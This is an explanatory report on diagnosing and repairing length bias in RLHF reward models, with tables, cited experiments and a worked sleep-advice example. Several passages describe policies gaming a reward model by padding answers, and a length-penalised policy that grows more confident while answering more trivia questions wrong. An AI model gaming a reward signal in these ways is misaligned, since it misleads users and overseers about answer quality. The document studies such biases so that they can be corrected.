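To repair a reward model, a developer must first find the fault, but different faults can have the same effect on its scores. In the sleep example, the reward model gives the long answer 1 point more than the short one, although both contain the same three tips. Any of the five faults could produce that extra point.

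### Five explanations for one extra point

The table gives an observation that would point to each fault. A reliability plot is a graph of predicted probabilities against observed frequencies.

| Fault | Where the extra point comes from | Observation that would single it out | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators disagree | 73% of annotators always prefer long answers and 27% always prefer short ones | When the same people judge more pairs like this one, each stays on the same side | Whose preference the chatbot should follow |
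| Spurious feature | Annotators chose the more accurate answers, which were usually longer | Padding an answer raises its score but not how often people choose it | Which other features the reward model relies on |
| Distribution shift | The training data had few long answers, so the reward model is extrapolating | Padding raises the score too much only when it makes an answer longer than those in the training data | Why the reward model extrapolated upward |
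| Miscalibration | 55% of annotators prefer the long answer, which should earn it 0.20 points | A reliability plot for pairs of different lengths shows predictions that are too strong | Whether length should earn even 0.20 points |
| Wrong target | 73% of annotators prefer the long answer at a glance, but the developer only wants better sleep | The scores match annotators' choices, but experts or later outcomes show no benefit from the extra length | Whether the experts or the outcome measure are the right judge |

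Measuring the symptom more carefully doesn't separate these explanations. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and longer responses tended to score higher. All five faults predict this, and the longer responses may also have been better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares accuracy on pairs where the longer response won with accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won. A model that ranked by length alone would get every pair right in the first group and every pair wrong in the second. But a smaller gap could also appear if annotators do prefer longer responses, because a shorter winner would then be an exception to their usual preference.

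A reward model can also favor longer texts without that preference causing many of its errors. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression to estimate how reward models would choose between two texts of equal length. In one test, the models had to pick the more pleasant of two situations. They all favored longer descriptions, and 10 extra tokens multiplied a description's odds of being picked by 2 to 4. Yet their estimated accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of their ordinary accuracy, because the pleasant and unpleasant descriptions were about equally long.

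A good first test is to repeat the earlier comparison with padding instead of headings. An even split between the padded answers and the originals suggests a spurious feature or distribution shift, while a 55–45 split in favor of padding suggests an exaggerated preference. If 73% prefer the padded version, the score gap is right for these annotators, and the remaining possible causes are disagreement and a wrong target. Padding may make an answer clumsier, but the comparison is still fair because the annotators judge the same text that the reward model scores.

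The right second test depends on the result of the first. After an even split, the developer can repeat the experiment with answers no longer than those in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case in which the implicit rewards from direct preference optimization correlated weakly with length on familiar pairs but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. That pattern suggests distribution shift, although a shortcut that does little harm on familiar text can also show up only on new text.

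After a 55–45 split, the developer needs to know whether the reward model is overconfident in general or only about length. If its predictions are also too strong for pairs of equal length, shrinking all the scores may be enough. If they are too strong only when the lengths differ, the model gives length too much weight. People may prefer longer responses only slightly. In another study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, a language model instructed to prefer longer responses matched about 57% of the human labels in two large datasets. If length were the only clue, that would justify a gap of 0.28 points between the longer and shorter responses' scores.

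When annotators split 73–27, the developer needs to know who gave which label. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates a separate bias coefficient for each annotator, which is impossible with the many datasets that don't record annotators' identities. Even with these coefficients, someone has to decide whether a person's liking for long answers is a bias to remove or a preference to keep. If nearly all annotators prefer the padded version, only a different kind of judge can reveal whether the target is wrong. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality, in which case similar annotators would probably repeat the mistake.

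### One error rate, several possible causes

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied two versions of a public reward model with 435 million parameters. Both were trained on three datasets, and the second was also trained on a fourth, from Anthropic. The first version scored the annotator's choice higher in 57% of the Anthropic dataset's 160,800 pairs, and the second did so in 74%. *SEAL* calls the second version's remaining 26% "alignment resistance".

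Noisy labels alone could produce this figure. In HelpSteer2, an average of 74% of annotators sided with the majority. If that share held for every pair, a reward model that always sided with the majority would contradict 26% of individual labels without misjudging what most people prefer. A lower resistance score isn't necessarily better, because a reward model trained on these pairs could reach zero by memorizing every label, including the careless ones.

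Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, and used those two labels to infer which response it would prefer. Where there was a preference, it matched the annotator's on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked the annotator's way, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. The original label may therefore be wrong in many of these "resistant" pairs.

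The two models could also share a mistake, or GPT-4 Turbo could be applying a different standard. In this dataset, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, while the researchers combined the two criteria with one fixed rule. GPT-4 Turbo also had no preference on 73% of the pairs. When the researchers read the responses themselves, they often found the two indistinguishable, and they conclude that confusion in the dataset contributed significantly to the resistance.

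On another 8% of the pairs, the first version agreed with the annotator and the second did not. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator on 47% of these, which is close to what arbitrary labels would produce.

In a third check, the researchers looked for a spurious feature by having another language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the wrong response rose by 13%. This is evidence that tone affects the scores, but it doesn't show how much of the original 26% disagreement came from tone.

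Several new annotators could judge a sample of the resistant pairs to help separate the causes. If they side with the original label, the reward model is wrong by the annotators' standard. If they side with the reward model, the label was probably a mistake or followed a different instruction. If they split evenly, the pair has no clear winner for the model to learn.

### What can go wrong when the repair comes first

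Developers often skip the diagnosis and correct for length directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that this can move a policy from one bias to another. Length, confidence and flattery tend to be correlated in varying ways, so a policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may raise it by changing something else, such as how confident or flattering it sounds.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the scores of a leading reward model, minus a penalty for each token. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels. They then tested the model on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions, for which it also had to state its confidence.

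| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. But with the stronger penalty, the policy became more confident while getting far more trivia questions wrong. Most of the increase in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers think the penalty discouraged hedging, because hedges add length and reward models favor confident wording. They did not test directly whether the policy was exploiting the reward for confidence. The size of the drop in trivia accuracy is also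 uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy under the stronger penalty. Flattery did not change significantly.

There was also little to repair, since training without a penalty had lengthened the responses by only 12 tokens and left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. The penalty was a demonstration, but a developer could make the same mistake by assuming that every reward model has a harmful length bias. Fein and colleagues found that some recent reward models already penalize padding too much.

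A second experiment tested an existing correction that fits a curve to scores and lengths across many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. On general chat prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the researchers also measured the correlation among 64 responses to each prompt.

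| Reward model | Chat prompts, before | Chat prompts, after | Math problems, before | Math problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

On chat prompts, all four recent reward models ended up favoring shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On math problems, all four ended up favoring longer responses, and did so more strongly than they had favored either longer or shorter ones before. The fifth, older model did improve by this measure.

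Correcting scores for length can create a length bias. Suppose a question about a date gets answers of 50 and 150 words, both scoring 0, and a request for an essay gets answers of 250 and 350 words, both scoring 2.5. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers, the best-fitting line rises by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation, which reflected a harmless difference between the prompts, but it also puts the shorter answer to each prompt 1 point ahead.

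In the experiment, when a language model compared the selected chat responses, with an adjustment for length, the correction made two of the five reward models slightly worse and two slightly better. One model's accuracy on math problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The activation repair from Fein and colleagues, which compares long and short answers to the same question, did better. It brought the correlation on chat prompts closer to zero in all five reward models and improved the selected responses for all but the AllenAI model, the only one that had originally favored shorter responses. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

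*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even when the true reward of every test response is known. The proof applies the same length correction to the same reward model and varies only the starting policy. Removing the reward for length makes a policy's answers worse if its longer answers usually contain more good advice, and better if they usually contain more padding. The proof assumes that the test responses come from somewhere other than the policy, so testing on the policy's own responses can reveal more.

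The researchers therefore recommend using the repaired reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then measuring true reward along with length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias.

### Mixed faults and conflicting repairs

Most of the faults can occur together. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer one point above a short one, and 55% of annotators prefer the long one. Their preference accounts for 0.20 of that point, and the other 0.80 could come from a shortcut, poor extrapolation or both. A developer who wants to match annotators' choices should remove only the 0.80. If the developer has no interest in length, the 0.20 is also a mistake, caused by a wrong target, and the developer should remove the whole point.

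The same part of the score can't be both a spurious feature and a wrong target. A reward for length, for example, is a wrong target if annotators chose answers partly for their length, and a spurious feature if length was only correlated with something else they wanted. Fixing one fault can make another worse.

| Repair | What it can fix | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more labels from similar annotators | Distribution shift, noisy estimates | A wrong target, which the reward model learns more faithfully |
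| Keep only the majority's choice | Careless labels | Disagreement, by hiding the minority and widening score gaps |
| Remove the effect of length | A spurious feature, or a wrong target that involves length | Scores for prompts that need long answers |
| Shrink all the score gaps | Overconfidence that affects every pair equally | Gaps that were already the right size |
| Train a reward model for each group of users | Disagreement between groups | Distribution shift, since each model sees less data |

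The third conflict has occurred in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which two methods for removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Applying only part of a correction can help identify the error. The developer subtracts, say, a quarter, half and three quarters of the estimated length effect and measures the true reward of each resulting policy. If a partial correction beats no correction but the full one does harm, the full correction was too strong. If every amount makes the policy worse, length probably carried useful information. The researchers did not run this test in their best-of-N experiment. It requires a measure of true reward, so for an answer about sleep, the developer would have to decide whether to measure users' choices, an expert's opinion or how well people slept.
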